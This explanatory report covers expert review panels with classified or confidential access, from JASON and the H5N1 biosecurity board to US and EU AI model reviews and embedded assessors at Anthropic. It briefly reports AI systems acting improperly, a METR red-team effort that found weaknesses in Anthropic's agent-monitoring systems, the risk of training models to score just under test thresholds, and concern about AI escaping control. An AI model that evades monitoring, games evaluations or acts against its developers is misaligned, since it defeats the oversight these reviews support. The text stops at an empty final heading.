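# How expert review panels with classified or restricted access influence government and AI company decisions

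## What restricted-access panels are and what they are for

A restricted-access panel is a group of outside experts whom a government or company allows to see classified or confidential material so that they can advise on a decision. The American government has used such panels since at least 1960, first on nuclear weapons and missile defence, and later on intelligence, biological weapons and computer security. AI developers have recently begun to give outsiders similar access to parts of their work. The sponsor is the body that commissions a review and usually pays for it. The reviewed party is the agency, laboratory or company whose technology or practice the experts examine, and it is often also the sponsor. The decision-maker is whoever has the authority to act on the findings.

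Before the United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, officials had to know whether ageing warheads would still work if explosive testing ended permanently. The evidence lay in secret weapon designs and test data, so physicists without access to it had to rely on the judgment of others. In 1995 JASON, a self-governing group of mostly academic scientists with top-secret clearances, concluded that experts could vouch for the weapons without testing them. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, credits that study with allowing President Clinton's administration to sign the treaty.

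In open science, before anyone relied heavily on a claim like this, referees would read the paper, a rival laboratory might repeat the measurement, and reporters would call people who disagreed. Secrecy removes nearly all of these checks. JASON members told Finkbeiner that small, isolated communities of government scientists produce classified work, that nobody can send it out to referees, and that it can drift away from reality without anyone noticing. Rival laboratories can't repeat experiments they don't know about, and officials who show files to reporters risk punishment. The members speculate that JASON has saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that would not have worked, but the group keeps no formal tally of what became of its studies.

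### Clearances, need to know and company secrets

American classification rules come from a presidential order, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system. An official classifies information by formally determining that it needs protection from disclosure, and picks one of three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

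The same order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. Outsiders can do little to enforce this rule. People who already hold the information may challenge its classification internally, and members of the public may request the release of particular records, but neither route helps much if someone wants to judge a decision before it is made.

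A security clearance is a government's permission for a person to see classified information up to a given level. An older executive order, *Access to Classified Information*, requires officials to investigate the person's background before granting one. The person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know before seeing any classified information. Under the 2009 order, a need to know is a determination within the executive branch that someone requires specific information to carry out, or help with, an authorised government function. A scientist with a top-secret clearance who is advising on earthquake detection therefore has no claim to see warhead designs. An official, not the panel, decides what the panel needs to know, and that official may work for the agency under review.

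The government requires advisers who see classified information to sign a non-disclosure agreement and to hold a clearance, which it grants only after investigating their backgrounds and judging them suitable. A cleared adviser who leaks can face criminal, civil and administrative penalties, including the loss of all further access. A company relies mainly on the non-disclosure agreement. It can sue over a breach or end the arrangement, but it has no equivalent of the state's background investigation. Criminal law gives it some protection, since in the United States the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes the theft of trade secrets a federal crime.

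Company confidentiality is a firm's own restriction on material it holds, which it enforces mostly by contract. The firm decides what is confidential, and no public rule sorts such material into levels. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, outside assessors cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the architecture of the models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it keeps secrets because some information would help malicious people and some, such as the details of training, is commercially valuable. Commercial secrecy causes problems for reviewers. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's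 risk. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The public can read a different version of a document from the one the experts reviewed. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, an unredacted copy of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's own written assessment of the dangers the model poses. Anthropic then gave METR a further version on March 3. When METR (2026) published its review, it still expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one.

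### The main types of panel

The panels differ mainly in who controls them.

| Type | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it sees | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governing standing group (JASON) | Its own leadership | Government sponsors | Secrets relevant to the sponsor's question | The sponsor |
| Statutory board (the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Nuclear weapons sites and their records | The Secretary of Energy, and the public where secrecy permits |
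| Presidential or agency committee | The president or agency it advises | The government | What the agency opens to it | The president or agency head |
| One-off panel | Whoever wants the question answered | Usually the same body | Material on that question | The sponsor, often the public too |
| Government testing institute (the UK's AI Security Institute) | The government, which hires the staff | The government | AI models, sometimes before release, and relevant state secrets | The government and the developer, and the public in part |
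| Embedded assessor (METR at Anthropic) | The company, by agreement | The company or the assessor's own funders | Internal systems and staff, with exclusions | The company, and the public after any redactions |

The columns on appointment and payment deserve the most suspicion. According to Finkbeiner, the Department of Defense chooses its other scientific advisers, who often come from the defence industry. AI companies can have similar ties to their assessors. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded assessor, Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Non-profit assessors would use their own money, which would remove one hold the company has over them, but the company would still control their access.

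Some organisations fit more than one row. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, each more or less a one-off. In the pilot exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Since October 2026 it has also had six people working inside Anthropic. Asking what access METR had for a particular piece of work is more useful than asking what kind of body it is.

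State secrecy and company secrecy are also starting to overlap. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires several departments to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. An outsider would presumably need permission from both the government and the developer to fully check such a measurement.

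### What counts as influence

In this report, influence means a difference between the decision that was made and the one the decision-maker would have made without the panel. Even a small difference counts, such as a three-month delay or an extra safeguard. Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who studied how governments use research, drew the same comparison in her 1987 address *Evaluation for Decisions*, complaining that after most evaluations things go on much as they would have if nobody had done the study.

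A panel has influence when it changes a decision, whether or not its advice is correct. It can have a great deal of influence by wrongly condemning a workable design that the agency then cancels, and none if it correctly finds a design unsafe but the agency builds it anyway. Being cited doesn't prove influence either, since an official can make a decision first and then find a report that supports it. The political scientist William Gormley, quoted in the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), thinks that when officials do use science, it more often reinforces an opinion they already hold than changes it.

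Under this definition, a panel that confirms what the decision-maker was going to do anyway has no influence, even though the confirmation may have been useful. The definition also makes Finkbeiner's account of the test ban harder to prove than it looks, because even if the JASON study was flawless, Clinton might have signed without it.

Weiss also distinguished the ways people use research. The National Research Council's summary of her scheme lists four categories, one of which covers legal mandates to apply evidence. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, by Alkin and King, uses three broad categories, which are enough here.

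Officials sometimes base decisions on research. On JASON's advice, the Pentagon's research chief cancelled a programme to build an electrically powered "rail gun" for the army. The group had found that the gun could outshoot conventional artillery, but that shrinking it to fit on a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs.

Research can also change how people understand a problem without settling any particular choice. In *Evaluation's Impact*, lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Weiss gives the example of DARE, a programme in which American police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Evaluations found that pupils who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Schools kept the programme anyway, but about eight years after the first results, many of the districts her team studied had cut it back or dropped it. Weiss thought this was partly because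 the research had slowly changed people's views and partly because the drug crisis had faded.

Research can also justify a choice already made. Its findings hardly matter when, as Weiss described, agencies fund a lot of academic work and so gain grateful professors who support them when Congress reviews the budget (summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*).

These categories blur in practice, and the National Research Council doubts that officials could always say which one applied. They are still useful for thinking about secret advice, because secrecy seems to help some uses and hinder others. Weiss thought direct use was rare. It needs a well-defined decision, someone with the authority to make it, a question that turns on information, and clear findings that arrive on time and don't offend strong political interests. A good restricted-access panel starts with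 several of these in place. JASON, for example, takes only specific, answerable questions from agencies that have asked for its help. But secrecy should hinder the slower kind of use. Weiss found that ideas from research reach policymakers through their staff, commissions, newspapers, interest groups and loose networks of specialists. A classified report can't reach them by most of those routes, so if the first reader ignores it, it has fewer chances to change anyone's mind later.

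### Why a reviewed party might want a review

Some organizations seek review because they want to know the answer. Government sponsors described to Finkbeiner a hypothetical agency director whose technology isn't working. His advisory board is reluctant to cancel it and recommends further research. He suspects the board is being polite, so he asks outsiders who have no reason to be. AI companies get something comparable when they let people attack their defences. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

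Trust is another motive. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators after a run of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers did not expect, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). After such incidents, a company's assurance about its own product isn't worth much, and an outsider's may be worth more, though how much more is uncertain. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025, the AI Security Institute argued that independent testing can check a company's claims and support public confidence, but that the science was too young for a test to certify a system as safe. In September 2026, evaluators were still telling NPR that their methods fell well short of assuring good behaviour.

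The least flattering motive is to spread responsibility. Weiss noticed that policymakers like commissions because the members argue out the hard questions among themselves, and a politician can then embrace the report without fearing much opposition. If the decision later goes wrong, respected panel members can share the blame. An AI company that releases a model after an outside review could use the reviewers in the same way, whatever they concluded.

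These motives can coexist in the same organisation, and outsiders can't observe them directly, but the terms of the review offer some clues. A sponsor that only wants to learn loses nothing by keeping the whole report secret. One that wants trust has to let the reviewers publish their findings, including those it dislikes. One that wants cover may only need to announce that a review took place.

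## Setting the question and the panel's powers

Most of these terms are in the panel's mandate, a written statement of the questions the panel must answer, the powers it has and whom it reports to. The sponsor normally writes the mandate before the experts have seen any evidence, and a few words in it can decide much of the outcome. In 2011 and 2012, an American board reviewed the same bird flu research twice and gave opposite advice. Its members then argued over how officials had set up the second review.

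### The bird flu papers

Two teams had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent his to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 59% of those known to have caught it, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). The papers warned that the virus might evolve to spread between humans, but also described methods that could help someone make it do so.

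The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both studies. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), writes that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. The department then asked the board for advice. The board had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out.

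After hundreds of hours of closed discussion, the members agreed unanimously that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The department accepted this and passed it to the authors and editors as a non-binding request, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The department also promised a secure way to give the full details to scientists with a legitimate need for them. The editor of *Science* said his response would depend heavily on a written plan for sharing those details.

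No such plan appeared. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could build the system quickly, partly because of American and Dutch export rules on sensitive information, as CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to take the job on. The WHO experts favoured full publication, and the American government then reconvened its own board to review revised versions of the papers.

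The board met on March 29 and 30. Its task, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), was to assess how someone might misuse the revised manuscripts, weigh the risks and benefits of communicating the results, and recommend whether to communicate them and "to what extent". Members heard unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild and received a classified security briefing. At the end of the first day, the government issued a new policy for vetting dangerous research.

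The biggest change was probably a clarification. Many people, including board members, had believed that the airborne virus was as deadly to ferrets as the natural one. Fouchier's revised paper stated clearly that ferrets infected with the airborne virus did not die. He said the original had also reported this, but less explicitly. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, suspected that without this clarification members would have voted against the original manuscripts again, even with all the other new evidence, according to *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* (Yong, 2012).

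This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The second approval was conditional on Fouchier making some scientific clarifications and not adding information that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. The short public statement that NSABB (2012) issued after the meeting left out these conditions, which emerged in the full report about two weeks later.

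The two sides disagreed about the facts as well as the risks. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, and that knowing them might help people track the virus in the wild. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the strain he had started from, and that the data would not soon be of much use to existing surveillance.

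On April 19 NIH's director announced that he and the health secretary accepted the advice (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's later. The board's first recommendation had a small influence, delaying publication by a few months.

### Osterholm's complaint and the reply

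Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six dissenters. On April 12 he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Someone leaked the letter. He said he wasn't alleging a sinister motive, and thought officials had mainly wanted a way out of an awkward position.

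CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) lists Osterholm's objections. He objected that the experts who spoke about how easily others could copy the work did the same kind of research, so the board's advice would affect them, and that nobody from frontline surveillance came to say whether the data would be useful there. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had heard, partly because it ignored the risk of careless scientists repeating the experiments in unsuitable laboratories. Fouchier had also told the meeting about a further mutation, not in the paper, that raised the same problem, and Osterholm expected the next manuscript to bring the board back to where it had started.

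Patterson replied on April 25 that he had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the revised manuscripts and not to reconsider the advice on the originals. Her other answers appear in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). NIH had sent members a draft agenda on March 21 and could find no comments from him. An official from the Department of Agriculture and another from the World Health Organization had covered surveillance. The board's own members were impartial experts, and many of them had told her that the briefing was thorough. (Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News, though it reported both letters in detail.)

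Osterholm and Patterson also contradict each other on a matter of fact. According to Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, Osterholm said he had recommended disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite. Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. The meeting was closed, so outsiders have little evidence for judging who is right.

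Patterson was right about the wording of the task, but that answers only part of the complaint. Maher reported that officials had in effect ruled out partial publication, which left members to choose between full publication and none. The written charge still asked "to what extent" the results should be published, so the board could formally recommend partial publication even though the government had already found it couldn't carry that out.

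A better-balanced meeting might have voted differently on Fouchier's paper, where four changed votes would have reversed the result. But even Osterholm, the meeting's harshest critic, voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, four months after joining a unanimous recommendation against full publication. The new information evidently persuaded him.

### Four choices in the mandate

Whoever writes a panel's mandate first has to decide who may ask the question. The natural candidate is the body that has to make the decision, since it knows which decisions are coming, can open its files and can act on the answer. In 2012, however, the body asking the question also had a stake in the answer. NIH had funded the research, its staff arranged the meeting, and the director of the NIH institute that paid for the studies joined the debate as a non-voting member. Ehrlich proposed a presidential commission with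 its own staff and budget that could convene itself and set its own agenda, with the funding agency playing only a limited part in discussions of work it had paid for. A panel like that can raise subjects its sponsor would prefer to avoid. It can also spend a year on a report that no decision-maker is waiting for, which is the sign that it is too independent. When the sponsor asks the question, the warning sign is that an interested party chooses the speakers as well as the question.

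The next choice is how narrow to make the question. Narrow questions are easier to answer and harder to dodge, and JASON insists on technical ones for roughly this reason. The bird flu board had to weigh public health benefits against the chance of terrorism, which involves values as well as evidence. It might have done better to settle first whether any virus described in the paper was both airborne and highly lethal in ferrets. Members were still split on that when they voted. But a question can be so narrow that it misses the reason for asking. It is probably too narrow if members keep raising a worry that the chair rules out of order, or if the same dispute returns with every new manuscript.

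Experts sometimes find that the sponsor has asked the wrong question, so the mandate should say whether they may widen it. In 1949 the scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission on the hydrogen bomb gave moral as well as technical reasons against building it. Permission to widen the question lets a panel report a danger that its sponsor hadn't thought of, but it also gives the sponsor an excuse to dismiss the whole report as politics. A reasonable compromise is for the panel to answer the question as written and put anything else in a separate note. The bird flu board did something similar when it urged the government to write rules for experiments that make animal viruses more dangerous, and to build the controlled-access system that no one had been able to work out in February. Extra recommendations like these tend to fail when they have no named recipient and no date.

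The timing of the review is the choice most likely to make the others irrelevant. The board saw the H5N1 work after the experiments were finished, when it was too late to control anything but the text. It concluded that institutions ought to identify such research early, and the government's new policy moved review towards the funding stage. Early review leaves more options open than late review, including not doing the experiment, but reviewers have to guess at the results because the evidence doesn't exist yet. A review is too late if the panel reports after the sponsor has announced the decision, or if the only answers left are yes and no.

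### From advice to veto

The mandate also has to say what happens once the panel has reported. The possibilities form a ladder.

| Power | What follows the panel's finding | Example | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The decision-maker may ignore it | The biosecurity board | Officials publicise the review but never say what they did about it |
| Advice with a duty to answer | The decision-maker must accept or reject it in writing, with reasons | The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The decision-maker accepts everything and changes nothing |
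| Trigger | A regulator may open a formal procedure | The EU's scientific panel on AI | The panel never uses the power, or the regulator never acts on it |
| Hold | The project waits unless a named superior overrules the panel | An arrangement Ehrlich raised for biosecurity research | The superior overrules it as a matter of routine |
| Veto | The project stops | Rare for outside panels, since governments tend to keep this power for agencies | The reviewed party starts hiding evidence, or the panel is afraid to approve anything |

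A panel that only advises is easy to arrange, because a company or agency is likely to show more to people who can't stop its project, and experts can speak freely when their words don't have legal force. But the company or agency is free to ignore the advice. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that reviewing a model without any consequence isn't meaningful oversight. She also objected to letting the reviewed companies help design the review.

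A veto fixes that problem but creates others. A panel that can stop a project is in effect a regulator, so the people it stops will want reasons and an appeal, which are hard to provide when the evidence is secret. Its mistakes also do more harm. Intermediate powers are meant to attach some consequence to a finding while leaving the decision with someone who has to answer for it publicly. Ehrlich left open whether her commission should have the power to impose a hold, with appeals to a cabinet member or the National Security Council.

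### Executive Order 14409

The US government's current review of AI models is formally at the bottom of this ladder but somewhat higher in practice. The White House order of June 2, 2026 gave the Treasury, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) 60 days to build two things.

The first is the classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A model above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models are over it. The second is a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Officials may not use this part of the order to require a licence or any other approval before release.

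The order doesn't list the conclusions that officials may reach at the end of the 30 days, and the public can't look them up in the framework, which the White House has said it will keep secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy also reports that while officials were writing the framework, the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days through an export control order, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before the wider launch. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks companies comply with the administration's wishes because they would rather not find out what happens if they refuse. The order describes the review as voluntary, but companies can't easily ignore an adviser that could use export controls.

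There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing the test tasks would show foreign governments which attacks American officials worry about and which they know how to detect. A developer that knew the exact tests could also train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should be classified.

She objects that secrecy about everything else leaves the whole process to officials' discretion. She points out that for decades the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which export controls applied, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. She wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether it will need a review. The review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Officials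 would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes (proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay, or restriction under a named law) and explain their choice in writing. Developers could appeal to a different authority. She would also publish the criteria for choosing the organisations that get early access (about 100 in August) and yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed and with what results.

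Leicht is more willing to accept government discretion. He wants the government to send outside evaluators into AI companies to investigate incidents and monitor safety practices, and to decide separately on every further step. He admits that anyone who distrusts the administration will find this less reassuring than proper rules, but he doesn't expect Congress to pass them in time.

He may be right about Congress, but that is a reason to act before there is a statute, and it does little to justify hiding the procedure. Keeping test questions secret offers some protection, but it's much harder to see what an enemy would learn from the length of a review or the list of possible outcomes. A developer needs that information if it wants to object.

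### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has published far more of its procedure. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains how the panel works.

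The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". It can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual calculations), and the Commission can also designate smaller models that have an equivalent impact. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to give the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and the developer's contact details.

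Getting evidence is harder, because the panel has no right of its own to a company's documents. If a third of the members agree (20 people on a full panel), a member acting as rapporteur can ask the Commission to request documents from the company. The rapporteur must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office can refuse. So the panel may have to persuade the AI Office that there might be a problem before it has the evidence to check.

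An alert from the experts allows the Commission to demand information from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes. It can also lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The Commission decides whether to act on an alert and how far to go.

The Commission originally planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its full investigative powers began in August 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But it didn't appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, so there were no experts to send an alert for the first ten months of that period.

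There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert since. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on November 5, mentions a special meeting on October 9 about AI models escaping their developers' control and AI systems that improve themselves, but no alert. The panel met again on November 23, in person for the first time, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Meanwhile, the AI Office has used its own powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of these requests concerned safety and security.

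This makes the alert less necessary than it was, since the Commission no longer needs one to begin asking questions. It could still matter if the Commission were reluctant to act, because a majority vote of its own experts would be awkward to ignore. Whether the AI Office could follow up quickly is another matter. It has about 125 staff, and it took months to get to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

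The American reviewers can see a model before release if its developer agrees, but outsiders can't read the criteria for the review. The European experts have public criteria and can act without the developer's agreement, but they depend on the Commission for confidential evidence.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose that an AI company asks a panel, "Is our new model safe enough to release?" The panel can't really answer this. It doesn't know which dangers count, how much risk is too much, what kind of release the company is planning or when it will decide. Almost any report would be consistent with almost any decision. An answerable version might read:

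> On March 15, 2027, the chief executive will decide whether to offer the model to all paying customers. By March 1, tell her whether the model, with its release safeguards running, can break into our simulated corporate network without human help in more than 5% of attempts, each lasting up to 24 hours. Answer "yes," "no" or "cannot tell." If you answer "yes," she will limit the release to named security partners. If you answer "cannot tell," she will delay the release by up to 30 days while we supply what you lacked. Report any other serious danger in a separate note, which she will read before deciding.

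The company chose the 5% figure because it decides how much risk to accept, but the panel can use the note to say that the figure is too high. The panel would need at least 60 independent attempts, since even a model that failed all 60 could have a true success rate of nearly 5%. The panel can answer "cannot tell" so that the company doesn't gain by withholding access. A "no" would cover only this kind of attack, so the chief executive couldn't honestly announce that the panel had found the model safe.

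## Choosing members and keeping them independent

A well-drafted question won't help the chief executive much if her company has filled the panel with people who already agree with the company or hope to work for it. Sponsors like to call their panels "independent", which can mean at least four different things.

Members are independent in appointment if the reviewed party does not choose them and cannot dismiss them. They are financially independent if they, and any organisation that employs them, can afford to lose the work. Their career independence depends on the jobs they have held and might want next, since it's hard to condemn the work of a former colleague or a future employer. They are independent in reporting if their findings reach the decision-maker without passing through anyone the findings might embarrass.

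A panel can be independent in some ways and not in others. The US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board checks the quality of work at the Air Force Research Laboratory. It advises the secretary of the Air Force, who outranks the laboratory, so the laboratory can't easily suppress a bad review. But the secretary also nominated the 14 members who joined in July 2026, and several had held senior posts at organisations including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and the laboratory itself (Smith, 2026, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*). Former insiders often know where the weak points are, which is a good reason to include some of them but a weaker reason to fill the whole board with them.

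### How JASON chooses its members

JASON is strong where the Air Force board is weak. About 20 physicists, mostly theorists, founded it in January 1960 to advise a government still alarmed by Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Some accounts date the group to 1958 or 1959. According to Finkbeiner, its leaders appoint themselves and invite the other members, and members stay as long as they like unless the leaders ask them to quit.

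JASON looked for members with significant research, a tenured professorship at a research university, and a willingness to give up much of the summer (Puzzanghera, 2002, *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers*). Tenure helps members stay independent because a defence agency can't take away their main job. They also depend less on the fee than they might, since it was $850 a day in 2004 and they could have made ten times as much advising industry. Officials can't appoint members, but they can keep someone out by denying the security clearance that every member needs.

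Finkbeiner contrasts JASON with the groups most like it, such as Britain's Blackett Group, which advises the Ministry of Defence. Sponsors created those groups and help choose their members, who typically leave after a few years. When Gerald Joyce was about to become JASON's head in 2011, he had been a member for 14 years, which was still less than the median. Members who stay that long can remember what an agency promised them a decade earlier.

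A group that picks its own members also tends to pick people like the ones it has. JASON began adding scientists from outside physics only in the 1970s, after some acrimony, and biologists only in the 1990s. In 2011 about 10% of its members were women, the same share as in 2002. An outside sponsor might reasonably push such a group to change, as one did in 2001.

### The break with DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's arm for risky research, had paid for much of JASON's work for about four decades. In late 2001, it insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused because it decided that they fell short of its standards, and DARPA cancelled the group's contract, worth $1.5 million a year.

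A DARPA spokeswoman gave a different reason for the cancellation. She told Puzzanghera that military technology had moved towards computing after the Cold War while JASON had stuck to physics. Members replied that nearly 40% of them had doctorates in fields other than physics, and that the group had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. They suspected that DARPA wanted some control over their agenda. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reported that congressional staff widely saw the move as political, and JASON's findings did not fit well with the Bush administration's views on missile defence and nuclear testing. But nobody has proved that motive, and DARPA's director declined to comment.

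DARPA may have been right that JASON needed more expertise in computing, since ten reports on biology don't show that the group knew enough about software. But DARPA could have asked for that expertise without naming three particular people. Joyce later planned a better arrangement, in which he would ask JASON's regular sponsors which kinds of expertise they needed most and let the group choose the scientists.

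The refusal nearly ended JASON. DARPA supplied almost half of its budget, and other agencies' money came through DARPA's contract, so the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies also lost their way of paying for JASON studies, though they weren't part of the dispute. Some of the delayed work concerned counterterrorism, a few months after the September 11 attacks. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, asked Congress to restore the funding. In a letter published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he argued that members chosen by the Pentagon could not give it objective advice. The White House science adviser publicly praised the group.

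On May 10, 2002, JASON signed a $3.3 million contract with the Pentagon office that oversees DARPA, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). JASON had about 15 studies waiting. Its members had kept control of appointments because they were willing to lose their funding, and they were fortunate that powerful people wanted it restored.

### The contract of 2019

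The new arrangement lasted 17 years. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, explains that by the end MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government, held a five-year contract to manage JASON. Each study required a "task order", in effect a small contract of its own, which the agency that wanted the study added to MITRE's contract. This let any part of the government use the group without negotiating from scratch.

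In November 2018 the Pentagon sought bids for a new five-year contract. On March 28, 2019, just before the old contract ran out, it cancelled the competition and offered to pay for one study instead, which would have left other agencies unable to commission any. The research office that had rescued JASON in 2002 was now trying to drop it and wouldn't tell Aftergood why. The Defense Department said elsewhere that closing the group made "economic sense". JASON cost about $7 million a year, out of a defence budget of $700 billion, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*.

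This time JASON had another sponsor to turn to. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, had three JASON studies under way, on cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium. On April 25 it took over JASON's funding until at least the following January. A week later members of Congress from both parties wrote to the acting defence secretary to ask what had happened. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) saw no point in forcing an indifferent office to remain the sponsor when the NNSA and Congress both wanted the group to survive.

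Congress partly followed that logic. *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), a section of the defence act for 2020, gave the job of arranging JASON's contract to the Pentagon's acquisition chief instead of Mike Griffin, the research chief who had wanted to end it. The contract must let other national security agencies commission studies, and each agency must pay the full cost of its own, including a share of overheads. The defence secretary can't end the arrangement without giving Congress 180 days' notice and a report on where else the government would find comparable advice.

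Even so, the Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its next budget, and the House had to add $3 million for overheads, according to FAS. By May 2026 the group had about 70 members, and MITRE's contract was due to end on August 27. The notice in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* invited only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres to express interest in the follow-on contract, because of the "need for unbiased research". It isn't clear who holds the contract now.

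### What several sponsors protect, and what they don't

JASON has survived attempts by two sponsors to cut it off, mainly because other sponsors had unfinished work with it. An agency halfway through a plutonium study has a practical reason to defend the people doing it, whatever it thinks of independent advice. Having several sponsors also lets one part of the government use JASON to check ideas that another part favors. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department arms-control official, said he paid $20,000 for JASON to review a proposed "hafnium bomb", which its supporters hoped would fit the power of a small atomic bomb into a hand grenade. JASON found fatal flaws in the proposal. A group that worked only for the bomb's supporters would probably never have been asked to review it.

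The most obvious gap in this protection is that the agencies share a single contract, so one office can still threaten JASON's work for all of them, as offices did in 2002 and 2019. The company that holds the contract also manages the members' clearances and the secure rooms where they read secret files, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). Without those services, the scientists would still be independent but couldn't read the files. JASON also has no budget of its own for studies it chooses. Joyce told Finkbeiner that it worked on "billable hours", and an agency that dislikes its answers can stop requesting studies.

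Defense News' 2019 editorial *Pentagon's Jason group is not worth mourning* argued that JASON was not worth saving because the National Academies, research institutes such as RAND, and private companies could supply as much brainpower. They probably could, but the editorial also admitted that some of these alternatives have corporate interests, which is the problem JASON was meant to avoid. The editorial's better point was that the Pentagon often ignores all of its advisers.

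### Team B

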